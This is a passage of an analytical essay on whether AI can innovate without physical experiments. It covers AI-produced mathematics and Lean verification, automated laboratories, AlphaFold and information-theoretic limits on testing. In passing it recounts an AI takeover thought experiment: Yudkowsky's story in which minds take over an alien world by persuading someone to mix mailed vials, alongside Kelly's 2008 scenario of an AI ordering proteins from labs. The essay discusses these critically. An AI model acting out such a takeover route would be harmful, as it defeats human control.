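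The score also went out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, so the evidence for those is much stronger than for the rest.

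One of the results with a Lean proof concerns the Riemann zeta function. Its zeros, the complex numbers at which it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that every zero, apart from a well-understood family, has a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This is much weaker than the hypothesis, but nobody had previously ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for error, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check.

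Human readers have to check the manuscripts without Lean proofs, and some had serious faults. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. The company revised 14 more. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in frontier mathematics. But a human mathematician rarely publishes hundreds of results at once, some of which depend on others that nobody has confirmed.

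The manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI chatbot, about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence, since the chatbot can also be wrong. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

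OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of them. The true success rate may be higher, because *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times Australia, describes the manuscripts as the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each published result cost about eleven times that, which is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such problems usually take.

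### The Riemann hypothesis

A much stronger result came six weeks later, on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read.

The volunteers who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives their reasons. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same raw proof, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several independent checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard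 set theory is sound.

Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* says Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed the search towards certain approaches, though by his own account the AI far surpassed him in the final stages. He doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, will consider an award only after at least two years have passed since an eligible publication and mathematicians have generally accepted the proof.

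Mathematics is a counterexample to Kelly's second premise, that only experiments and prototypes can supply knowledge missing from the scientific record. No published work contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and finding one did not require a laboratory. The claim about pace also fails here, since confirming an answer to this 167-year-old question took about a day. People will need much longer to understand the proof, but that delay is due to human reading speed, not any physical process.

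### Putting algorithms to work

*AlphaEvolve*, by Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes a system that uses the same loop to improve working programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and a database keeps the best versions to build on. One result was a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The previous best method, based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work, needed 49.

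AlphaEvolve also worked on the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine wastes capacity if its memory fills up while its processors are still free, or the other way round. AlphaEvolve searched for a better assignment rule and tested each candidate in a simulator built from records of past workloads. Google put the best rule into use, and measurements across its data centres confirmed the simulator's prediction. The company says the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly.

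These are Google's own figures. The 0.7% gain is modest, but it applies to an enormous number of machines, and the company got it without building anything. The scheduling problem suited the method because the goal was easy to measure and the records already existed. Translating a program into another programming language should suit it too, because the old program specifies in detail what the new one must do, and engineers can run the same tests on both.

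### What a checker cannot confirm

A checker confirms only what somebody specified. The Lean community's guide, *Did you prove it?*, warns that a user can easily write and prove a complicated statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that is not the Riemann hypothesis. This is why the volunteers carefully compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's. Four days after OpenAI's October release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems.

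A formal proof can also differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code does not match the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but the computer never checked the argument in the paper.

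A checker also does not establish that a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Bloom objected that the model had found existing solutions in the literature that his website had not yet recorded. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that mathematicians have to judge whether a result matters.

For software, the specification is usually the weak point. A test suite covers a limited number of inputs, and a program can pass every test yet confuse its users or run badly on an old phone. The people who commissioned it may not know what they want until they try it. This may be one reason that, as Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes, Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September 2026 but not on software engineering.

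Engineers can trust a simulator only where they have compared it with measurements. Google had records of real workloads and could check the prediction afterwards on the machines. A simulator of a new material or a living cell may have no comparable record, and Goldberg's warning about simulated friction shows that even everyday objects can be hard to model. Automated search makes this worse, because a better search is more likely to find whatever the simulator gets wrong. If a simulator leaves out metal fatigue, it will score a thin, light bracket above a thick one, and a program that tries a million designs will probably select a bracket that cracks after a year.

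### Thoughts or results?

A defender of Kelly could say that the proofs are, in his phrase, "thoughts but not results". Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, says he knows of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's October results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout digital audio and imaging. He doesn't expect anyone to deploy it soon. By his formula, the saving for a billion data points would be less than one part in a billion, even before any overheads.

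Later in October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined, and a committee of five physicists accepted it in November. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely closely, so physical tests had given them most of what they needed before the proof. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, calls the proof a very important milestone but thinks it unlikely to change how physicists work.

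The opposing argument is that a proof is the finished product of a mathematician's work, so calling it a mere thought would also mean that Riemann and Erdős never had results. Aaronson himself is impatient with people who harp on the lack of applications. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical, as happened with earlier mathematics. Google's scheduling rule is already useful because it frees machines for other work.

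If the rule's effect on the physical world through Google's data centres counts as access, as Kelly could argue, then so does a person reading a printout, and the access claim excludes nothing. The second answer is therefore better for fields where a computer can judge the product. The first still applies to the goals Kelly had in mind, since nobody has a computational test for a cure for cancer.

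### How much innovation this covers

No standard statistic measures what share of innovation a computer can check. Governments classify research spending by industry and scientific field, and many projects mix computational and physical tests. A drug company may choose molecules with software and then spend years on clinical trials, and engineers simulate a new chip at length before a factory makes one.

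The share of innovation that can be tested by computation depends on whether one counts whole innovations or individual steps. Innovations whose every test is computational include mathematics, theoretical computer science and a good deal of software, but almost no medicines, materials or machines. They are probably a minority of all innovation, though an economically important one. The share is larger if individual steps count, because almost every branch of engineering now does some of its testing on computers.

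AI has not taken over even the fields that suit it best. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Those figures predate the October release and exclude unacknowledged use. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that proved the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI's rapid progress in those domains is a poor guide to its progress in fields where the tests are physical.

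## Experiments carried out by people, hired laboratories and robots

The head of a large biology laboratory may not have done an experiment herself in years. She reads the results, decides what to try next and asks somebody else to do it. If she can make discoveries this way, an AI might too. The access claim allows for this because it counts means of acting that a system borrows as well as its own. The AI in the scenario that Kelly criticized in 2008 also had no hands, and it emailed its protein orders to a dozen laboratories.

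### Ordering proteins online

Some laboratories now take such orders directly from software. Adaptyv runs an automated laboratory that receives protein designs over the internet, from people or from AI agents, and sends back measurements. Anthropic used it to test binders designed by two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Binders are proteins that stick to a chosen target molecule, as many medicines do.

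Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that Anthropic's protein-design campaign produced at least one working binder for 14 of 15 targets. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15% in the field. These are Anthropic's own results, but they show that the ordering part of the scenario is realistic.

They also support Kelly's doubt that the first batch would work. Suppose the scenario's self-assembling machine needs ten different proteins, each with an independent 27% chance of working. The chance that all ten would work on the first try is about two in a million. If the AI ordered twenty versions of each protein, it would have a 98% chance of getting at least one working version of all ten, but it would need another round of tests to find out which versions worked. The real odds are probably worse, since sticking to a target is much simpler than assembling into a machine.

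### Borrowing people's hands and data

Two AI systems from 2025 relied on people to run their experiments. One is Google's AI co-scientist, a group of agents built on the company's Gemini model that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Biologists tested some of its suggestions in the laboratory, including existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia.

The co-scientist's best-known success needed no new experiment. José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but had not yet published the answer. The co-scientist ranked the same answer first among its hypotheses after two days. The two times are not fairly comparable, because the team's years included the experiments, without which nobody would have known that the top hypothesis was right. The team had also already published part of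 the explanation, which gave the system a strong clue.

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, took part in more of the research cycle. It searched the literature on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested a way to treat it and a list of drugs to test. People tested the drugs on cells and gave Robin the data. Robin analysed the data, proposed another experiment and drew up a second list. The best drug on that list was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months. Ripasudil would still need clinical trials to show whether it helps patients with dry macular degeneration.

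Anthropic's enzyme discovery, announced in September 2026, began with data that other scientists had collected. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* how Claude agents searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for these enzymes and picked out 20 for a closer look.

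One of the 20 came from viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sat next to a gene for a mystery protein and a series of repeated stretches of DNA. The repeats resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, so Anthropic's claim concerns the wider system, which it calls ART. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and what ART does is still unknown.

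Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon disputed the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched that research. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and has studied them with colleagues for four years. He says his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI found unaided. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that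 it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to those conversations.

If Mestre's dates are right, his group knew about the system first, though that doesn't show that Claude learned of it from him. Yoon and colleagues say that records of the agents' work show Claude noticing the repeats as it read the DNA, which is some evidence that it found them independently. But a model that had seen a description of the system in training might notice the repeats more readily without saying why. People outside Anthropic can't settle the matter because they can't inspect the training data.

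The dispute matters less for the access claim, because on either account Claude depended on other people's physical work. Scientists had collected the samples, sequenced the DNA and run the 2022 experiment before the search began. An AI can therefore get its access to the physical world through work people have already done, which is further evidence against Kelly's view that existing data contain too little to be worth much thought. But the existing data did not reveal what ART is for, and Anthropic's scientists are running lab experiments to find out.

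### Turning advice into manual skill

The biologists who tested Robin's ideas already knew how to handle cells. A beginner with the same instructions might have ruined the experiment, because laboratory skill is partly tacit. People who have it cannot fully put it into words, just as a waiter cannot fully explain how to carry plates.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how far written advice can make up for missing experience. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory background to use either the internet without language models or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Participants worked without human guidance on a series of biology tasks, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

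The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference. But with so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, which they had not planned to do. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Access may thus have helped a good deal, made no difference or slightly reduced the chance of success.

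Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. This fits the idea that beginners need to watch a skilled person do the work. However, the trial doesn't isolate manual skill, because the models also gave wrong information on some tasks, and skill can't make up for wrong instructions. Models have also improved since mid-2025, and one that watched through a camera and corrected mistakes as they happened might teach better than one that answers typed questions. Still, the result suggests that when an AI relies on a person to carry out experiments, that person's skill limits what it can achieve.

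### How a robot laboratory works with a model

Robots don't need to pick up tacit skill from written advice, because engineers program their movements in advance. But the instructions have to be exact. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robot laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture containing the machinery of broken-open cells instead of in living ones. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it a mixture has produced by its brightness.

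The system worked in a cycle:

1. GPT-5 formed a hypothesis about what would lower the cost and designed a batch of mixtures to test it.
2. A checking program rejected any design that the laboratory could not carry out, for example because an ingredient was not in stock.
3. Other software turned each accepted design into a machine-readable protocol, a list of exact instructions for each instrument.
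4. Robots prepared the mixtures in plastic plates with 384 small wells each and left them to react, usually for 20 hours.
5. An instrument measured the glow, and software calculated how much protein each well contained.
6. GPT-5 received the results, wrote an interpretation of them in a notebook and designed the next round.

In six months the system completed six rounds, with 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures. Including work outside these rounds, the project used over 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest mixture produced the protein at $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 that another team had reported for the best earlier mixture. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre.

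The $422 figure comes from tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the same mixture yielded only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached it. So the robots helped find promising mixtures, but their measurements did not directly show how well a mixture would do in a tube. Smith and colleagues also took the $698 figure from the other team's paper rather than testing that team's mixture alongside their own.

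It is hard to say how much of the saving came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the other team's paper. By then staff had also improved two of the main ingredients. The study did not test a conventional optimisation program on the same robots, which might have found equally cheap mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) also cautions that the result concerns one protein in one system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on twelve other proteins, they detected nine.

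People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the supplies, and loaded and unloaded the machines. In the first round, results from identical wells sometimes varied by more than 40%. Staff changed several stock solutions, and the typical variation fell to 17%. They also bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, although most of the enzymes on its list were not for sale.

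GPT-5 made few serious mistakes that got past the checks. Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two kinds of sugar, so the plate produced no protein.

A second robot laboratory, at the University of Illinois, had already improved enzymes in a similar way. Singh, Lane and colleagues describe the system in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*. It combines machine learning and language models with laboratory robots, and needs only an enzyme's sequence and a number that measures how well each variant performs. CABBI (2025), the bioenergy research centre behind the project, reports four rounds in four weeks and fewer than 500 variants for each of two enzymes. One enzyme became 26 times as active and the other 16 times.

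### When the laboratory misreads its own results

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Its software chooses a recipe, and robots mix and heat the ingredients. A program then identifies the product from its X-ray pattern. If the product is wrong, the software adjusts the recipe and tries again. The developers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they described the compounds as novel.

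Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues re-examined the evidence and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which atoms of different elements share positions at random. The A-Lab's targets contained the same elements in an orderly arrangement, and the two arrangements can produce very similar X-ray patterns. Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, accepted that a person could analyse the patterns more carefully, but said the project had still shown what an autonomous laboratory can do.

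That defence is fair about the robots, since nobody disputes that they mixed and heated powders for 17 days with little help. But a discovery also requires identifying the material correctly, and a faster robot would make more identification errors, not fewer. These errors do extra damage in an automatic cycle, because the software treats a failed recipe as a success, stops trying to improve it and may base later recipes on it.

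Despite the dispute, Periodic Labs, which a co-author of the A-Lab paper helped found, raised $300 million in 2025 to build automated laboratories for the physical sciences. Software for reading instruments has also improved. Anthropic reports in *Claude accelerates protein design* that it gave Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw data on chemical samples. The model finished its two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity of one sample at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. This is encouraging but very limited evidence, and routine purity checks are easier than deciding whether a powder is a new material.

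### What kind of access an AI needs

An AI doesn't need a body of its own, even in fields where the tests are physical. A body might not have helped GPT-5 much. Its experiments used 480 plates with a total of 184,320 wells, and even a dexterous humanoid robot would have filled them far more slowly than Ginkgo's specialised machines did.

The defensible version of the access claim is that a system needs a channel to the physical world, meaning a way to send instructions out and get measurements back. A program that gives advice somebody may or may not follow, and never learns what happened, has only part of this channel. It can still be useful if its first suggestion is good, but it cannot correct a bad one.

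How much an AI can do with its access to experiments is more informative than whether it has access at all. GPT-5 tested over 1,100 mixtures a week on average but got a complete round of results only about once a month. The Illinois system tested fewer than 125 variants of each enzyme a week and got results every week. The two projects had different goals, so these figures don't show which arrangement was better. Testing many ideas at once suits a broad search, but quick results are more useful when each experiment depends on the last. A system also needs fewer experiments if it chooses them well.

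The reactions in Boston usually took 20 hours, but the rounds took weeks. Much of that time presumably went on running plates through shared instruments, obtaining supplies and fixing problems. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. More machines and better logistics could shorten such delays, but not the reactions themselves.

Cheaper robots would not necessarily make experiments cheap. Smith and colleagues say that materials, not staff, account for most of the cost of an automated laboratory. However many experiments an AI designs, someone has to buy the materials for each one that is run. This is partly why proofs have come faster than medicines. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports Anthropic's view that AI has advanced more slowly in the life sciences because checking results there is expensive.

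Owning a laboratory matters mainly through its effect on access to experiments. Anthropic could have kept hiring laboratories, but in 2026 it built its own. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that the company wanted a single team to do everything from training Claude in biology to running the experiments. An owner can also decide whose work goes first and change the equipment to suit a project, while a customer has to wait its turn and the laboratory may refuse its order. Still, a company that owns a slow laboratory with unreliable instruments has worse access than a customer of a good laboratory.

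## How many experiments better reasoning can save

GPT-5 tested 29,527 mixtures to make one protein more cheaply, and a better chemist might have needed far fewer. Kelly's argument implies that such savings are small. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he wrote on The Technium in 2008, adding that thinking may be only a small part of science. He is right that nobody can produce a measurement by thinking, but a good reasoner may be able to answer a research question with fewer measurements, or with ones that other people made years ago.

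### Inventions that came late

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly probably by the futurist Michael Anissimov, argues that people often have all the parts of a discovery long before they put them together. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight was in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, yet nobody saw a cell through a microscope until 1665. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek device from about 100 BC, used some 30 bronze gears to show the positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, and nobody built anything as complex for 1,400 years afterward.

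These cases are only limited evidence against Kelly's premise that the missing knowledge isn't in the existing record, because we remember the combinations that worked. An ancient inventor had thousands of plausible ones to choose from and no way to know which would work. The Montgolfier brothers had the right idea in 1783 and still sent up empty balloons, then a sheep, a duck and a cockerel, before any people. Some of the parts, such as cheap cloth or sufficiently clear glass, may also have been unavailable.

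The reply's smallpox example is weaker. It says Indian doctors knew how to inoculate people by about 750 BC and asks why vaccination took until 1796. The date looks like a slip for the 8th century AD, and the earliest clear records of inoculation come from 16th-century China. Vaccination also depended on knowing that cowpox, a mild disease of cattle, protects people from smallpox, and nobody could have worked that out from inoculation. Dairy workers had noticed it, and Edward Jenner tested it on a boy. The delay was partly a failure to think about an available observation, as the reply says, but thinking could not have led to vaccination without that observation.

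*Think Twice* also lists four ways to speed up experimental research: run each experiment faster, learn more from each one, run many in parallel, and choose better ones. Its example of a faster experiment is dropping a speck of diamond in a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A fall from the tower takes a little over three seconds, and a fall of one millimetre takes about 14 milliseconds, so the small version is over 200 times as fast. This works because gravity accelerates a speck and a cannonball equally. Ageing has no such small version. Researchers can study worms that live for a few weeks, but then have to find out how much of the result applies to people.

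The other three methods don't shorten any single experiment. Better sensors might get as much information from ten cells as cruder ones get from a million. As an example of parallel work, the reply describes a robotic system that measures the effects of 1,536 compounds in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. It also cites the Second World War, when, by its rough guess, innovation ran three or four times as fast as before. Governments achieved this largely with money, staff and parallel effort. The Manhattan Project, for example, built plants for several methods of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work best. Copies of an AI could provide the extra staff, but somebody would still have to build plants like these.

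*Think Twice* suggests that, by choosing better experiments, a higher intelligence might learn from ten what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. It offers no evidence for these numbers, but a simple calculation shows that a saving of that size is possible and that there is a limit to how much can be saved.

### The smallest possible number of tests

Suppose exactly one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus, and each is equally likely to be the one. A technician who tests them one at a time will need about 512 tests on average and 1,023 at worst, since the last sample needs no test if all the others are clean. A better technician mixes drops from 512 samples and tests the mixture. The result shows which half contains the infected sample. She then does the same with 256 samples of that half, then 128, and so on, and finds the infected one after ten tests.

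Nobody could guarantee an answer with nine. Nine tests with two possible outcomes each can produce only 2⁹ = 512 different patterns of results, too few to give each of the 1,024 samples its own pattern. In general, telling apart N equally likely hypotheses with k such tests requires

2ᵏ ≥ N, or k ≥ log₂ N.

Unreliable tests raise the number. A perfect test that splits the possibilities in half provides one bit of information. If each test gives the wrong answer with probability p, it provides at most

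1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. For p = 0.1 this comes to about 0.53. The technician needs ten bits, so she needs about 10 / 0.53, or 19 tests, on average. A practical plan would take somewhat more, because this figure assumes the best possible use of every result.

Good design therefore cuts the worst case about a hundredfold, from 1,023 tests to 10. A more intelligent technician would still need ten, unless she knew something else about the samples. If travel records showed that only 32 of the donors could have been exposed to the virus, five tests would be enough. Reading the literature can save experiments in the same way, by leaving fewer possibilities to test. More informative measurements also help. An instrument with 1,024 distinguishable readings, each pointing to a different hypothesis, could identify the right one in a single test.

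Reducing the number of tests doesn't always save a similar amount of time. The technician could number the samples in binary, from 0000000000 to 1111111111, and prepare ten mixtures in advance, the first from all samples whose first digit is 1, the second from all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. All ten tests could then run at once, in the time of one. But a laboratory with enough equipment could also run 1,023 separate tests at once. In this case better reasoning saves materials, and it saves time only if equipment is scarce.

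Most scientific problems are harder to divide in half than the blood samples. Pooling works because blood mixes and one positive sample makes the whole pool positive. A biologist with 1,024 theories of ageing may have no experiment for which half the theories predict one result and half predict another. She also can't be sure that the true theory is among the 1,024. The formula gives the number of tests needed to choose from a list, but much of the work in science is finding out what belongs on the list. Surprising results often reveal what is missing from it, which is one reason researchers can't plan all their experiments in advance.

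### Colliders and the missing test

A reader of *Think Twice* named particle accelerators as the best example of a area where intelligence helps least. Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, but accelerators have no equivalent of Moore's law. As other things speed up, the slowest parts will limit overall progress.

The physics of a ring-shaped collider shows why. Magnets bend the protons round the ring, and the highest energy the magnets can handle, in billions of electronvolts (GeV), is roughly

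0.3 × magnetic field in teslas × bending radius in metres.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was designed for a field of about 8.3 teslas and a bending radius of 2,800 metres, which gives an energy of about 7,000 GeV. Ten times the energy would require magnets ten times as strong, a ring ten times as large, or a combination of the two. Better engineers might find stronger magnets or a different way to accelerate particles, but they couldn't shrink the experiment the way one can shrink the Tower of Pisa experiment.

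Without the machine, physicists may have no test that separates the theories they care about. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, makes this precise. For two theories A and B,

odds after a result = odds before × P(result given A) / P(result given B).

If A and B assign the same probability to every result anyone can obtain, the fraction is always 1 and the odds never change, however intelligent the reasoner is. A reasoner might still prefer A because it is simpler, but that preference would come from the odds before the evidence.

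Physicists can still learn more from old data without a new collider. By 2011, they had used precise measurements of other particles to estimate that the Higgs boson, if it existed as the standard theory described, probably had a mass below about 160 GeV. Earlier searches had excluded masses below 114 GeV. The Large Hadron Collider later found the particle at 125 GeV, between these limits.

### The webcam and the falling apple

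Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks people learn far less from data than they could. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, the average person has an IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to flash brighter or dimmer, one star per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which encode a picture of another universe. A second picture arrives ten years later, and by the third they have worked out much of that universe's physics. They eventually take over the aliens' world by persuading someone there to mix some vials that arrived in the post, which closely resembles the peptide scenario that Kelly mocked the same year. All this takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens.

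Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though it might still rank Newton's theory higher. He accepts that there is a limit, and states it much as above: one additional bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he thinks the limit is so far above human performance that it gives little reason to hope a superintelligence would have to wait for data.

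The 2023 reply *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, by a computational physicist, argues that the problem is the kind of data, not the amount. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, so two apples should too. For two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds, each apple would move a little over a billionth of a metre towards the other. (The post gives a figure about ten times smaller because it doesn't divide the force by the apple's mass.) No webcam could detect this, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with billions of times as much force. The video shows two apples falling side by side without visibly approaching each other, which if anything looks like evidence against Newton.

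To measure the attraction between masses in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was also far too subtle for a webcam to detect. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts, and astronomers needed a long series of precise observations to establish this.

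The post includes a picture of an apple and one of grass, and reveals near the end that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so a superintelligence that confidently inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Commenters defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that both theories predict almost exactly the same fall, so the video isn't evidence for Newton over Einstein either. One suggested that a sufficiently able mathematician might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. This is a fair defence of what Yudkowsky wrote, since he claimed only that Einstein's theory would be under consideration, but it makes the claim less useful for forecasting. An engineer designing a satellite navigation system needs to know that clocks in orbit run at a different rate, and she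 can't learn that from a list of theories that merely includes the right one. Nor can we use the story to judge how much more a better mind would learn from scanty data, because Yudkowsky decided in advance that the aliens' universe had laws simple enough to find.

As an example of people doing a lot with little information, *Think Twice* cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only six by seven pixels, which it puts at 168 bits. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, so the portrait had room for several times the information required. The participants could recognise Napoleon only because they had seen pictures of him before, and no amount of extra detail would have let someone who hadn't do the same.

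### AlphaFold

AlphaFold resembles those participants, in that it needs little information about a new protein because its developers trained it on a great many old ones. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and measuring a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids, roughly as follows:

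1. It searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences.
2. It looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only alongside a matching mutation in the other, so paired changes are a clue that the two are close.
3. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from measured structures. It outputs a position for every atom, along with an estimate of how reliable each part of the prediction is.

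A blind competition that year tested predictions against structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. By July 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for over 200 million proteins, while laboratories had measured fewer than 200,000 structures.

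This is the best evidence against Kelly's view that computers can't replace experiments in biology. A researcher who needs a particular protein's shape can often look it up and go straight to the next experiment. But the ratio of a thousand to one overstates how many experiments this saves, because nobody would ever have measured most of those 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold also shows that a fast prediction can depend on a lot of earlier measurement. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, which scientists have been filling since 1971. At the commonly quoted cost of around $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also relies on evolution, because it compares the sequences of related proteins, which record mutations that organisms survived. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2021 that accuracy falls substantially when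 fewer than about 30 related sequences are available.

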